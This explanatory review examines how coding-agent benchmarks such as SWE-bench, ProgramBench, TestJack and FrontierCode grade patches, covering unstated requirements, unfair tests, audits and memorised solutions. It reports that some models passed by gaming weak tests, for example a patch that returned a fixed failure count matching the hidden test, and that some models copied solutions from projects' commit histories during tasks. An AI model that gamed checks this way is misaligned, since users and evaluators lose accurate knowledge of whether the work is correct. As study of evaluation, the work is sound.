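| Setting | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete report, no questions allowed | 54.8% |
| Incomplete report, one agent that can ask | 61.2% |
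| Incomplete report, separate agent looks for gaps | 69.4% |
| Complete report | 70.4% |

When a separate agent looked for gaps, asking questions recovered nearly all of the performance lost to the missing context. The agents asked questions on 68.8% of the issues, averaging three per issue. They resolved 76.9% of the issues where they asked nothing, close to the 77.6% resolved by the agent without questions, which suggests they were mostly right not to ask. Kimi K2.6 asked questions on 87% of the issues, averaging nearly nine per issue, and also resolved 69.4% overall.

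These gains probably don't carry over to edge cases. An issue report without its context can leave the problem unclear, and one answer may then determine whether an agent's repair succeeds. But an answer about an empty list usually changes only one branch of a function. When Fang and colleagues adapted Edwards and Schuster's method to ClarifyCodeBench, GPT-5.5's score rose by 1.2 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.6.

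A model can also report its choices after writing the code, as Wu recommends. Fang and colleagues turned CONTRA into an add-on for Claude Code that does this. In their demonstration, a developer asks the agent to support Brotli, a compression format, in a Python library for web requests. The agent adds it and reports success. The add-on points out that the new code also accepts other formats that a supporting package happens to handle, and that Brotli needs a newer version of that package than the library requires. Neither point would have been obvious to ask about beforehand, because both come from the code.

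On 40 small tasks, Claude Opus 5 with the add-on described the gap in the specification, the choice it made and an alternative for 46.3% of the decisions it reported, compared with 2.9% without the add-on. Claude Opus 5 also judged the reports, and the study didn't test whether reading them helped developers catch more mistakes.

### Running a program that already exists

Sometimes an agent can find the missing behaviour by running an existing program. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives an agent a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation. The agent must write a new program that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a competing set of 50 tasks, describes the design. ProgramBench's 200 tasks range from small utilities to the SQLite database and the FFmpeg video tool. The agent has no internet access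 and can take up to 1,000 steps over six hours.

Another agent, which could read the original source code, wrote the hidden tests. Each test has to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy version. A task's score is the share of tests the new program passes, but the task counts as solved only if the program passes them all.

The documentation covers only part of the behaviour, so the agent has to discover the rest by trying inputs. The four leading agents analysed in the ProgramBench paper spent 23–34% of their actions running the original program, but that share doesn't show how many of the runs used unusual inputs, such as an empty file.

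In Yao and colleagues' terms, the target is now B(G), everything the reference solution does, rather than B(P), what the specification requires. The agent doesn't have to guess what the author wanted. If `parse_range` were one of the tasks, an agent could enter "5-1" and see an error, then enter "1–5" with an en dash and see another. It would have to reproduce both, even if the second was an accident. That makes sense for a replacement program, because existing users may rely on accidental behaviour.

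A failed edge-case test therefore means something different in ProgramBench than in DevIntent. The agent could have found the correct behaviour by running the program, so it either never tried an input that would reveal that behaviour, or saw it and failed to reproduce it. However, the agent that wrote the tests had an advantage because it could see every special case in the source code, while an agent that can only run the program has to find the inputs that trigger them by trial and error. Vetto also reports problems with fairness and duplicate tests in the original benchmark, although it has an interest in promoting its own version.

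A model that adds a function to an existing project can also probe by calling neighbouring functions with null or an empty list before it decides what the new one should do. This takes none of the author's time. But running code shows only what the code does. If a neighbouring function silently returns 0 when given null, the model can't tell from the output whether the project's authors chose that behaviour or overlooked the case.

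## Repairs that pass the tests but miss unstated requirements

An agent repairing a program usually has better evidence of what the author wants than a model writing a new function from a docstring. The program contains checks, error messages, documentation and tests, and other code depends on how the faulty part behaves. Even if a bug report mentions only one input, this evidence often indicates how the program should treat related ones.

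One bug report concerned SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." The report doesn't mention points that do have an imaginary coordinate, such as (i, 1), but the error message makes clear that SymPy should reject them.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe an incorrect patch that passed all of the benchmark's tests. SymPy's check for imaginary coordinates wrongly rejected (1, 2) when evaluation was off. In that mode, SymPy leaves a number's imaginary part as an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true even if its value is zero. The coding agent CodeStory skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so its patch accepts (1, 2) but also accepts (i, 1). The developers' patch tests explicitly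 whether the imaginary part is zero, so it accepts (1, 2) and still rejects (i, 1).

### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for repairs, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review before accepting it. Each pull request had resolved an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request. The agent receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix. The developers' fix is the reference solution, and the tests they added or changed in the same pull request become the hidden tests. At least one of these must fail before the fix and pass after it. Others may pass both before and after, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything.

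OpenAI later hired 93 developers to screen out tasks with unfair tests, and the 500 it kept became SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro applies a similar method to larger changes in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. People reviewed the tests for the 731 tasks in its public set.

Developers write tests to confirm their own fix, so they may not test for errors that only a different fix would introduce. After SymPy's developers corrected the check for imaginary coordinates, they had little reason to test whether someone had switched it off.

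SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the pull request changed. Wang and colleagues ran every test file in each project on 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, three tools from early 2025 or before, so the models behind them are long out of date. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference solution passed. In one task from Django, a web framework, CodeStory wrote code to encode session data in an older format, but its output was apparently incompatible with Django's existing function for decoding that format. Django already had a test that exposed the problem, but SWE-bench didn't run it.

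### Differences from the reference solution

Running every existing test can't expose a mistake that no developer thought to test for. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, which looks for inputs on which a model's patch and the reference solution behave differently. It prompts GPT-4o-mini with both patches to write tests that pass on one and fail on the other. It keeps only the tests that pass on one patch in all 20 runs and fail on the other at least once. PatchDiff found such tests for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

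A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand.

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: broke something that had worked | 11 |
| Wrong: fixed the issue for only some valid inputs | 6 |
| Wrong: included an unrelated, harmful change | 3 |
| Wrong: contained a clear coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide | 51 |

One of the partial fixes was for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A setting in one of its clustering methods is meant to accept fractions between 0 and 1, but using one raised an error. Learn-by-interact's patch fixed only some of the faulty code, so some fractions still caused a different type of error.

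The undecided patches differ from the reference solution in ways that neither the issue nor the project's code settles. In Matplotlib, a plotting library, saving a figure to a file failed because one part of it, the canvas, could not be saved. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out and sets it to `None` when the figure is loaded, which is common practice, while the developers' patch keeps the canvas available after loading. The issue's only stated requirement is that saving works, so neither an agent nor a reviewer could tell whether the canvas had to be kept.

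Scaling up from the sample gives about 74 wrong patches among the 260. Another 23 patches failed existing tests although PatchDiff found no difference, which brings the total to 97, or 11% of the 877. Careful reviewers could not settle two thirds of the cases, and if all the undecided patches were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%. Wang and colleagues' study appeared at ICSE, a peer-reviewed software-engineering conference.

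The patches more often added behaviour than left it out. In 21 of the 77, the difference came from a change that the reference solution didn't make, and in four it came from the lack of a change that the reference solution did make. Thirteen of the 21 added explicit handling for further situations, such as one that made SymPy's check for vectors handle the input 0. Such additions can make code more robust, but changes beyond those in the reference solution caused eight of the 22 definite errors.

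Reference solutions can mishandle edge cases too. In Python, a tuple (a fixed list) with one item needs a trailing comma, as in `(1,)`. The developers' fix for one SymPy issue adds that comma to every tuple, so an empty tuple becomes `(,)`, which is invalid Python. Learn-by-interact's patch adds no comma to an empty tuple. Treating every difference from the reference solution as an error would penalise the better patch.

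### How TestJack audits a patch

TestJack, the system that Yao and colleagues built to re-check passing code, takes its requirements from the specification and uses the reference solution only to check its tests. An auditing agent, which runs on GPT-5.5, and a reviewing agent follow these steps:

1. The auditor sets up three copies of the project: one with the model's patch, one with the reference solution and one with no patch. Hidden tests that pass on the unpatched copy provide no evidence that the patch works.
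2. It divides the specification into separate requirements and notes which of them the hidden tests cover.
3. It looks for weak points, such as code in the patch that no test runs, or values that appear to come straight from the tests.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a new test that must fail on the model's patch and pass on the reference solution.
5. The reviewer compares each new test with the specification and rejects any that demand something the specification doesn't require. It may not use the reference solution to infer requirements.

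TestJack refutes the attempt if at least one approved test fails on the patch. Anyone can rerun the test to confirm that the two patches behave differently, but the claim that the specification requires the tested behaviour still rests on a model's judgement.

One refuted patch added stepped slices to a small programming language. A slice selects part of a list, and a negative step selects items in reverse order. If `a` is [1, 2, 3], the assignment `a[::-1] = a` should reverse it to [3, 2, 1]. The patch copied items one at a time into the list that it was still reading from:

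- It copied the first item into the last position, giving [1, 2, 1].
- It copied the middle item onto itself, which changed nothing.
- It copied the last item, by now a 1, into the first position, leaving [1, 2, 1].

The benchmark's tests missed this because they only assigned lists separate from the one being modified, as in `a[::-2] = [50, 30, 10]`. The specification required negative steps, and a competent reader would expect them to work when a list is assigned to itself.

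TestJack can't catch a mistake that the reference solution shares. A test requiring SymPy to write an empty tuple as `()` would fail on the developers' fix, so TestJack would discard it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### What TestJack found

Yao and colleagues audited attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.5 and 5.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attempts came from five benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE, SkillsBench (13 coding tasks) and SWE-Marathon (two very long tasks). All the attempts on SWE-bench Verified and Pro were by GPT-5.6 Sol.

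| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

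DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the refuted attempts, so the overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects that one benchmark. The SWE-Marathon figure is based on only 28 attempts.

DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because its makers wrote their tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of SWE-bench. The rate may be high because DeepSWE's specifications list more requirements than a short bug report does, so a patch can violate more of them and an auditor has more to check. Models may also have seen the public fixes for SWE-bench Verified during training.

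On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack's figure for the share of passing patches that are wrong, 7.6%, is fairly close to PatchDiff's estimate of 11%. Correcting for wrong patches lowers the success rate by about six percentage points in both studies. The match may be partly coincidental because the studies used different methods and very different models, but neither suggests that most passing patches on this benchmark are wrong.

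### Stated and implied requirements in the refuted patches

The 34.4% includes patches that violated requirements the specification stated outright. Navidrome, a music server, needed to record each album's image files, and the specification said that the database "must add a new column" for them. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch never created the column, but it passed because the only graded test checked whether the program found a file called `cover.jpg`. Navidrome's existing database tests fail on the patch with the error "no such column", but SWE-bench Pro doesn't run them for this task.

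Another patch by GPT-5.6 Sol handled the example in the specification but missed closely related cases. The task was to move readers' notes from one record to another in Open Library, an online book catalogue. If a note conflicted with one at the destination, the program had to keep both and count a failure. If there is any conflict, the patch reports exactly one failure and abandons the whole move, including notes that could have moved safely. The hidden test contains one conflict and no other notes, so a fixed answer of 1 passes. Yao and colleagues point out that the specification's example mentions "one failure", and that its wording could be taken to allow abandoning the whole move. The fixed count is harder to defend, because the patch would report one failure even if there were five conflicts.

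The most detailed case, from DeepSWE, was a task to add a new way of storing cookies to HTTPX, a Python library for web requests. (Cookies are small pieces of data that a website asks a browser or program to store and send back.) The cheaper version of TestJack refuted 24 of the 42 attempts that passed the benchmark's tests. At least 11 of those 24 broke stated rules. Nine crashed when a program used the new store for a single request, although the specification required it to work wherever HTTPX accepted cookies, and two ignored a type of input that the specification named.

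The audit of these attempts also found mistakes that took more inference to avoid. A website can mark a cookie as secure so that programs send it only over an encrypted connection. A patch by Claude Opus 4.7 lost this mark when it imported cookies from an older store, so a program could later send them unencrypted. The benchmark tested cookie imports and secure cookies, but never the import of a secure cookie.

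A patch by GPT-5.5 removed dots from both ends of a cookie's domain name, so it wrongly accepted a cookie for "example.org." from the site "example.org". The specification called for standard domain matching, under which the two names don't match, but it didn't mention trailing dots. A reader would have to know the standard, or look it up, to get this case right.

Yao and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,545 refuted attempts violated stated requirements and how many violated implied ones. They also don't count cases involving null, empty or unusual text, although the auditor is instructed to try empty inputs and Unicode. The share of passing attempts that TestJack refuted solely for missing an implied requirement could therefore be anywhere between almost zero and almost 34.4%.

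### Deciding what a model could have inferred

For requirements that the specification leaves unstated, Yao and colleagues rely on their majority rule, with the models standing in for readers. A model skips a requirement if most of its passing attempts fail the new test for it. For a requirement q, they compute

ρ(q) = (models that skip q) / (models with at least one passing attempt)

If ρ(q) is at most 1/2, the requirement counts as inferable, and TestJack refutes every attempt that fails the test. Otherwise, the requirement counts as ambiguous, and failing the test doesn't count against an attempt.

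Suppose six models attempt a task whose specification doesn't mention empty input, and TestJack writes a test for it. The numbers here are invented.

| Model | Passing attempts | Attempts that fail the new test | Skips the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 1 | No |
| D | 2 | 1 | No, because half is not most |
| E | 6 | 0 | No |
| F | 3 | 3 | Yes |

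Three of the six models skip the requirement, so ρ = 3/6 = 0.5. The requirement counts as inferable, and TestJack refutes all 12 attempts that fail the test, including one each from C and D.

If D's other attempt had also failed, four models would skip the requirement and ρ would be 4/6, or about 0.67. The requirement would then count as ambiguous, and TestJack would refute none of the 13 failing attempts on this basis. A single attempt can therefore change the verdict on all the others. If the specification had stated how to treat empty input, TestJack would have refuted every failing attempt, whether or not D's other attempt passed.

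The rule gives a sensible result for Updo, a tool that monitors websites. The task was to send an alert after several failed checks in a row and announce a recovery after several successful ones. The reference solution resets its count of successes to zero just before it announces the recovery. All seven audited attempts announced the recovery correctly but reported the completed count, which was 2 in the test, instead of zero. The specification didn't say when to reset the count, and either choice is reasonable. Every model skipped the reset, so the requirement counts as ambiguous under the rule.

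The rule is less convincing when a mistake is common but avoidable. In a DeepSWE task for a program that counts lines of code, the user names an output format and a file, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The reference solution splits this text only at the first colon, so the file's path can contain colons. Many patches don't support such paths, and Yao and colleagues blame the specification for not mentioning them. But full Windows paths usually begin with a drive letter and a colon, as in `C:\out.csv`, so an experienced programmer might well think of this case even if most models didn't.

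Yao and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a requirement and still skip it because training based on tests doesn't reward untested behaviour, or because the instructions in coding tools often ask for minimal changes. This matters when judging whether a model understood the code, because TestJack would label a requirement that most models noticed but ignored as one they couldn't have inferred.

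The rule can also fail in the opposite direction. If the simplest code happens to handle a case correctly, most models will pass the test without inferring anything, as they did with the order of prime factors in DevIntent. TestJack would then count the remaining models as having missed a requirement that the specification may not have conveyed.

The six models are also not independent of one another. Three are versions of Claude Opus and two are versions of GPT, and models from one developer are likely to behave similarly. On SWE-bench Verified and Pro, where GPT-5.6 Sol made every attempt, ρ could only be 0 or 1. Any unstated requirement that this model consistently missed would count as ambiguous. Yao and colleagues report the rule's results only for the other three benchmarks, where the rule classified at least one requirement as ambiguous in 34 of 128 tasks.

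Those results come from a scaled-down version of TestJack, which audits up to three attempts per task and reruns any successful tests on the rest. It refuted 1,863 of the 2,931 passing attempts on these benchmarks, while the full version refuted 1,265. The two versions agreed on only about 916 refutations. Yao and colleagues mainly attribute the disagreement to underspecified tasks. Some of the extra refutations may also reflect real faults that the full version missed, since its auditor examined each attempt separately. In either case, the number of false passes found depends heavily on the method used.

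### Grading what maintainers expect

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, asks maintainers what they would accept, so it doesn't need models to judge what a reader could infer. Its tasks come from open-source projects, whose maintainers write the grading criteria and work more than 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are deliberately short, and the agent is supposed to work out the rest from the code.

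*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the grading in the first version, most of which the current version keeps. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Hidden tests check behaviour, and a language model can adapt them to harmless differences such as function names. Other checks cover the project's style, patch size, and whether the agent's own tests fail on the original code, as they should if they detect the bug.

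Each task's author looks for false passes by writing a deliberately lazy or incorrect solution and trying to get it accepted. The author looks for false failures by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference and checking that it passes. SWE-bench's method includes neither step.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more weight on "thoroughness", meaning correctness conditions that an agent should infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. Thoroughness is close to what Yao and colleagues mean by implied behaviour, except that a maintainer judges what an agent should have inferred.

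The table shows scores from 27 October 2026, with each model at its best setting for reasoning effort.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
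| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The two leading models lost about ten points between versions, while most of the others lost 20 or more. The leaders may be better at inferring unstated requirements, or they may be better at making big changes without errors, since the new tasks' reference solutions change 67% more files on average. These scores don't separate thoroughness from the other criteria.

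Some criteria concern the form of the code rather than its behaviour. In one task from the first version, the agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of long warnings and printed the remaining lines in the old way. The user would see the same text, but the maintainer still treated this as a blocker because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would affect only the first line. That is a good reason to prefer the maintainer's version, but the mistake is different from mishandling an edge case such as an empty list.

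Cognition reports that its review process often found subtle edge cases in the projects' own fixes. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project adopted, although Cognition doesn't attribute every difference to an edge case. This is another reason to be cautious about SWE-bench, which treats the adopted fix as correct.

Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people compare such tools. When it launched FrontierCode, it said it had no plans to publish the tasks, to keep them out of training data. That protects the scores from memorization but prevents outsiders from checking whether an agent could have inferred what the criteria require.

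Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* also uses short, informal requests. For contrast, it prints a 6,008-character SWE-bench Pro specification for a feature that looks up books by ISBN. That specification includes an instruction to log a warning and skip the result if a search returns more than one book. The sample request from Senior SWE-Bench has 639 characters and doesn't name any functions or variables. A fixed test suite would have trouble grading such open-ended work, so an agent follows experts' instructions to adapt the tests to each solution. The tests can also cover important project practices that the request doesn't mention.

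To count as a "tasteful solve", a patch must pass both the fixed tests and the adapted ones, score above 0.5 on a list of quality criteria, avoid adding too much code, and reach minimum ratings for following the project's practices and for taste. Around the benchmark's release in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the leaderboard with 24.0%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 with 19.4% and GPT-5.5 with 16.0%. These scores predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6. Snorkel AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it too gains if existing benchmarks look inadequate. The benchmark's headline score is also a weak measure of edge-case handling, since a patch can handle every edge case correctly and still fail because it adds too much code.

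## Tests that require what no reader could infer

A patch can also do everything a reader of the specification could expect and still fail. In one Django issue, `SelectDateWidget`, a form control for choosing a year, month and day, crashed when a request contained a very large number for any of the three. The issue didn't specify what the widget should return instead. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that for other invalid dates it already returned the values the user had submitted. A patch that did the same here would stop the crash but fail SWE-bench Verified's hidden test, which accepts only "0-0-0". Models that follow the surrounding code closely are therefore more likely to fail.

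This is a false failure, which the nested sets that Yao and colleagues use exclude by assumption.

### Narrow tests and wide tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of unfair test. A narrow test accepts only one way of implementing the requested behaviour, and a wide test checks for behaviour that the task never mentions.

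OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. One of its components draws diagrams of a program's classes, and a user complained that it ignored type hints. The user wanted an argument declared as a string to appear as `a : String`. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions but the hidden test file imports by name. If a patch has no function with that name, Python can't load the file and none of its tests can run, even if the diagrams are correct.

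The wide test is for SymPy's `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function missed the root 0 when a was a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17² are both divisible by 17. The developers' pull request fixed this along with two other issues and extended the function to values of p that aren't prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the benchmark's description includes only the missing root. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

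### OpenAI's two audits

The February 2026 audit covered 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they flagged. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests, and 5.1% had other faults.

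These shares don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model often failed. It found 82 flawed tasks, about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and left 362 tasks unaudited. The developers who screened the benchmark in 2024 had missed these flaws, although three of them reviewed each task. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

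It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways:

- Agents based on Codex, its coding tool, ran tests and studied each project's code. A researcher read their findings and made the final judgement. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
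- Five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. Their review identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken lies between these figures. OpenAI sorted the faults into overly strict tests (formerly called narrow tests), underspecified prompts (formerly wide tests), misleading prompts, and tests with low coverage. Low coverage is the opposite problem from overly strict tests, since it lets incomplete fixes pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in that category and the engineers put 9.4% there, so the 30% includes some tasks that are too easy to pass.

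This time OpenAI recommended no replacement and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for testing models. Ganhotra (2026) objects in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published the findings of both audits without the labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, outsiders can't check the judgements or calculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone. A separate audit in a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

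### Grading failed patches again

Reading a test can show that it would reject some correct patch, but not whether any model wrote one. Aggarwal and Hu looked for such patches among real attempts. They first had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's specification and tests and judge whether every reasonable fix would pass. They counted a task's tests as overspecified if both models judged that some reasonable fix would fail. By this measure, 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks had overspecified tests. On tasks already known to be overspecified or sound, the two models together flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the sound ones.

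The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Harder tasks were more likely to be flagged, but difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap. Among tasks that annotators thought would take less than 15 minutes, the figures were 41% and 93%.

Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the flagged tests. The new versions still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the reference solution. Aggarwal and Hu used them to regrade 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself, and 61% passed. Counting all of these as correct would change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions. However, only 43 solved tasks separated the first from the last, so small changes could reorder them.

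One flagged test requires an arbitrary result for invalid input. A Django user wanted a page to display a field as valid JSON and suggested a function to call. The hidden test also included a dictionary with a tuple as a key, which JSON can't represent, and required the output to be in Python's own notation. Patches that followed the user's suggestion raised a `TypeError` on this input. After Claude Opus 5.5 removed the case, all 20 regraded patches passed.

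Loosening a test can also let real mistakes through. Aggarwal and Hu measured this by forcing the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of the newly passing patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered. They therefore treat the gains from loosening as an upper limit on how much unfair tests lower scores.

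A reader might still have been able to infer a flagged requirement. The judges couldn't see the project's code, which might have settled some details, and they were told to flag a task even if most developers would probably make the choice the test required. Their most severe rating was for tests that depend on how the programmer wrote the fix, such as tests of a private function or an unstated special value like "0-0-0". These tests come closer to requiring what no reader could infer, and the judges gave this rating to 39 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (8%) and 115 in SWE-bench Pro (16%).

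### Where the missing requirements come from

OpenAI notes in its July audit that maintainers and contributors write issues and pull requests to work with one another, often through long discussions. The problem description, the code and the tests therefore don't always match.

Missing names are a particular risk in tasks that add features, according to *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), because the new names may not appear anywhere in the existing code. A specification summarised from release notes is likely to omit them too, because release notes describe changes for users, who rarely need to know which file contains a new helper function. The project's own tests, however, may import that function.

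Several newer benchmarks screen their tasks or write specifications to match the tests, which should make such gaps rarer. *SWE-sweep* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and fix bugs, used language models to screen out tasks with overly specific tests. Four people then reviewed 50 of the remaining bugs, and for every bug at least three agreed that any reasonable fix would pass. *FeatureArc* (2026) scans the tests for names missing from the specification and revises the specification before any model attempts the task.

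For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each specification with access to the tests but not the reference solution. Some problems remained, and 22.7% of the specifications were rewritten in a later review.

Supplying the missing names can give away part of the solution. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the model must write a function that picks a suitable language setting for Ansible, a tool for managing computers. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* compares two hints for this task. The short hint gives the function's name, arguments and the file it belongs in. The full hint is 13 times as long and also gives the command to run, the settings to prefer and the exception to raise. Once the specification names the exception, the task no longer tests whether a model can work out how to handle the error.

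The paper therefore recommends revealing only new names that either the code or the tests define and the other uses. On 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks, this averaged 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 under a rule modelled on SWE-bench Pro's own hints. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 69.5% of the tasks with the shorter list and 70–73% with longer ones. Names alone can't fix every unfair test, though. For example, a model couldn't infer from the function names in `SelectDateWidget` that the code should return "0-0-0".

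An unstated requirement doesn't always decide the result. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for configuring software deployments, lists 63 graded behaviours that its specifications never state, such as a deployment staying healthy for a fixed period. Seven checks of such behaviours failed in the recorded runs, but the same runs also failed checks of stated requirements, so removing those seven checks wouldn't change any result.

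An agent in ProgramBench can run the original program, but it still has to know what to type. The blog post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* describes a program for analysing protein sequences whose hidden tests use two commands, `hrum` and `kfreq`. The documentation supplied to the agent mentions neither, and the agent is unlikely to find them by trial and error.

### Memorized solutions

Training contamination, in which a model has seen a task or its solution during training, is a separate fault. It raises scores, whereas unfair tests lower them. Both faults can affect the same task, because a model that has memorised the developers' fix can pass a test that a careful reader would fail.

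In the February audit, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly call for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 referred to two Django versions, writing, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the project's release notes. Someone who saw only the finished patch might have thought that GPT-5.2 had worked out what the maintainers wanted.

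A model can also handle an unstated edge case because it remembers the developers' fix, and someone reading the patch could mistake this for inference. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the number of another Django task and part of its description, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the user name is null. It asked the model to recall the fix. GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' condition, `if username is None or password is None`, although the prompt hadn't mentioned passwords.

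Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also reproduced details of fixes from the benchmark. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how often they relied on memory when solving them. OpenAI had GPT-5 vary its prompts over up to 15 turns to draw out what each model remembered, whereas a model attempting a task ordinarily gets no such prompting.

OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but the scores there are also hard to explain by skill alone. The pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and every task whose main fault was low test coverage would score 76.7% by the OpenAI agents' labels and 75.3% by the engineers' labels. A score of 80.3% must therefore include tasks with some other main fault, at least 26 by the agents' labels and 37 by the engineers'. A model could have passed those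 by guessing, following the project's conventions or remembering the fix.

A model that passes such a test could also have looked up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. This differs from training contamination because the models found the solutions during the task.

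Aggarwal and Hu propose an experiment to separate recall from inference. Researchers would ask models for the unstated details that a test requires, with and without access to the project's code, and compare models released at different times. If a model supplies the name `edit_only` without seeing the code, it is probably recalling the name.

### When a failure is evidence about inference

Failing a hidden test is evidence that a model is bad at inferring unstated behaviour only if a reader could have inferred that behaviour from the specification. The invented figures below give three models' chances of passing two tests.

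| What the test requires | Model that infers well | Model that infers poorly | Model that has memorized the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour a reader could infer | 90% | 40% | 95% |
| Behaviour no reader could infer | 5% | 5% | 95% |

When a reader could infer the behaviour a test requires, the model that infers poorly fails 60% of the time and the one that infers well fails 10% of the time, so a failure is evidence of poor inference. Both models fail 95% of the time when no reader could infer the behaviour, so a failure doesn't show which is better at inference. On those tests, the model that has memorized the fix is 19 times as likely to pass as either of the others. No reader could infer DevIntent's rule about reversing a string without letters, so it belongs in the second row.

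In practice, the hard part is deciding which row a test belongs in. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that when models audited code, no model found the defect in 57 of 110 defective programs. The researchers first sorted these 57 by whether the visible tests had tried the input that failed, and they attributed 46 to untested edge cases. They then re-sorted the 57 by whether the specification determined the answer that the hidden tests expected. Two raters agreed that in 44 cases it did not. They agreed in only two cases that the specification settled the answer and the visible tests had never tried the input.

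The definitions and the raters changed along with the question, so the study can't show which change mattered most. A rater that took no part in the audit also found that the specification left most of the 57 cases open. But when given 11 of the items again, it repeated its earlier answer for only seven.

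## What the failures show about understanding purpose

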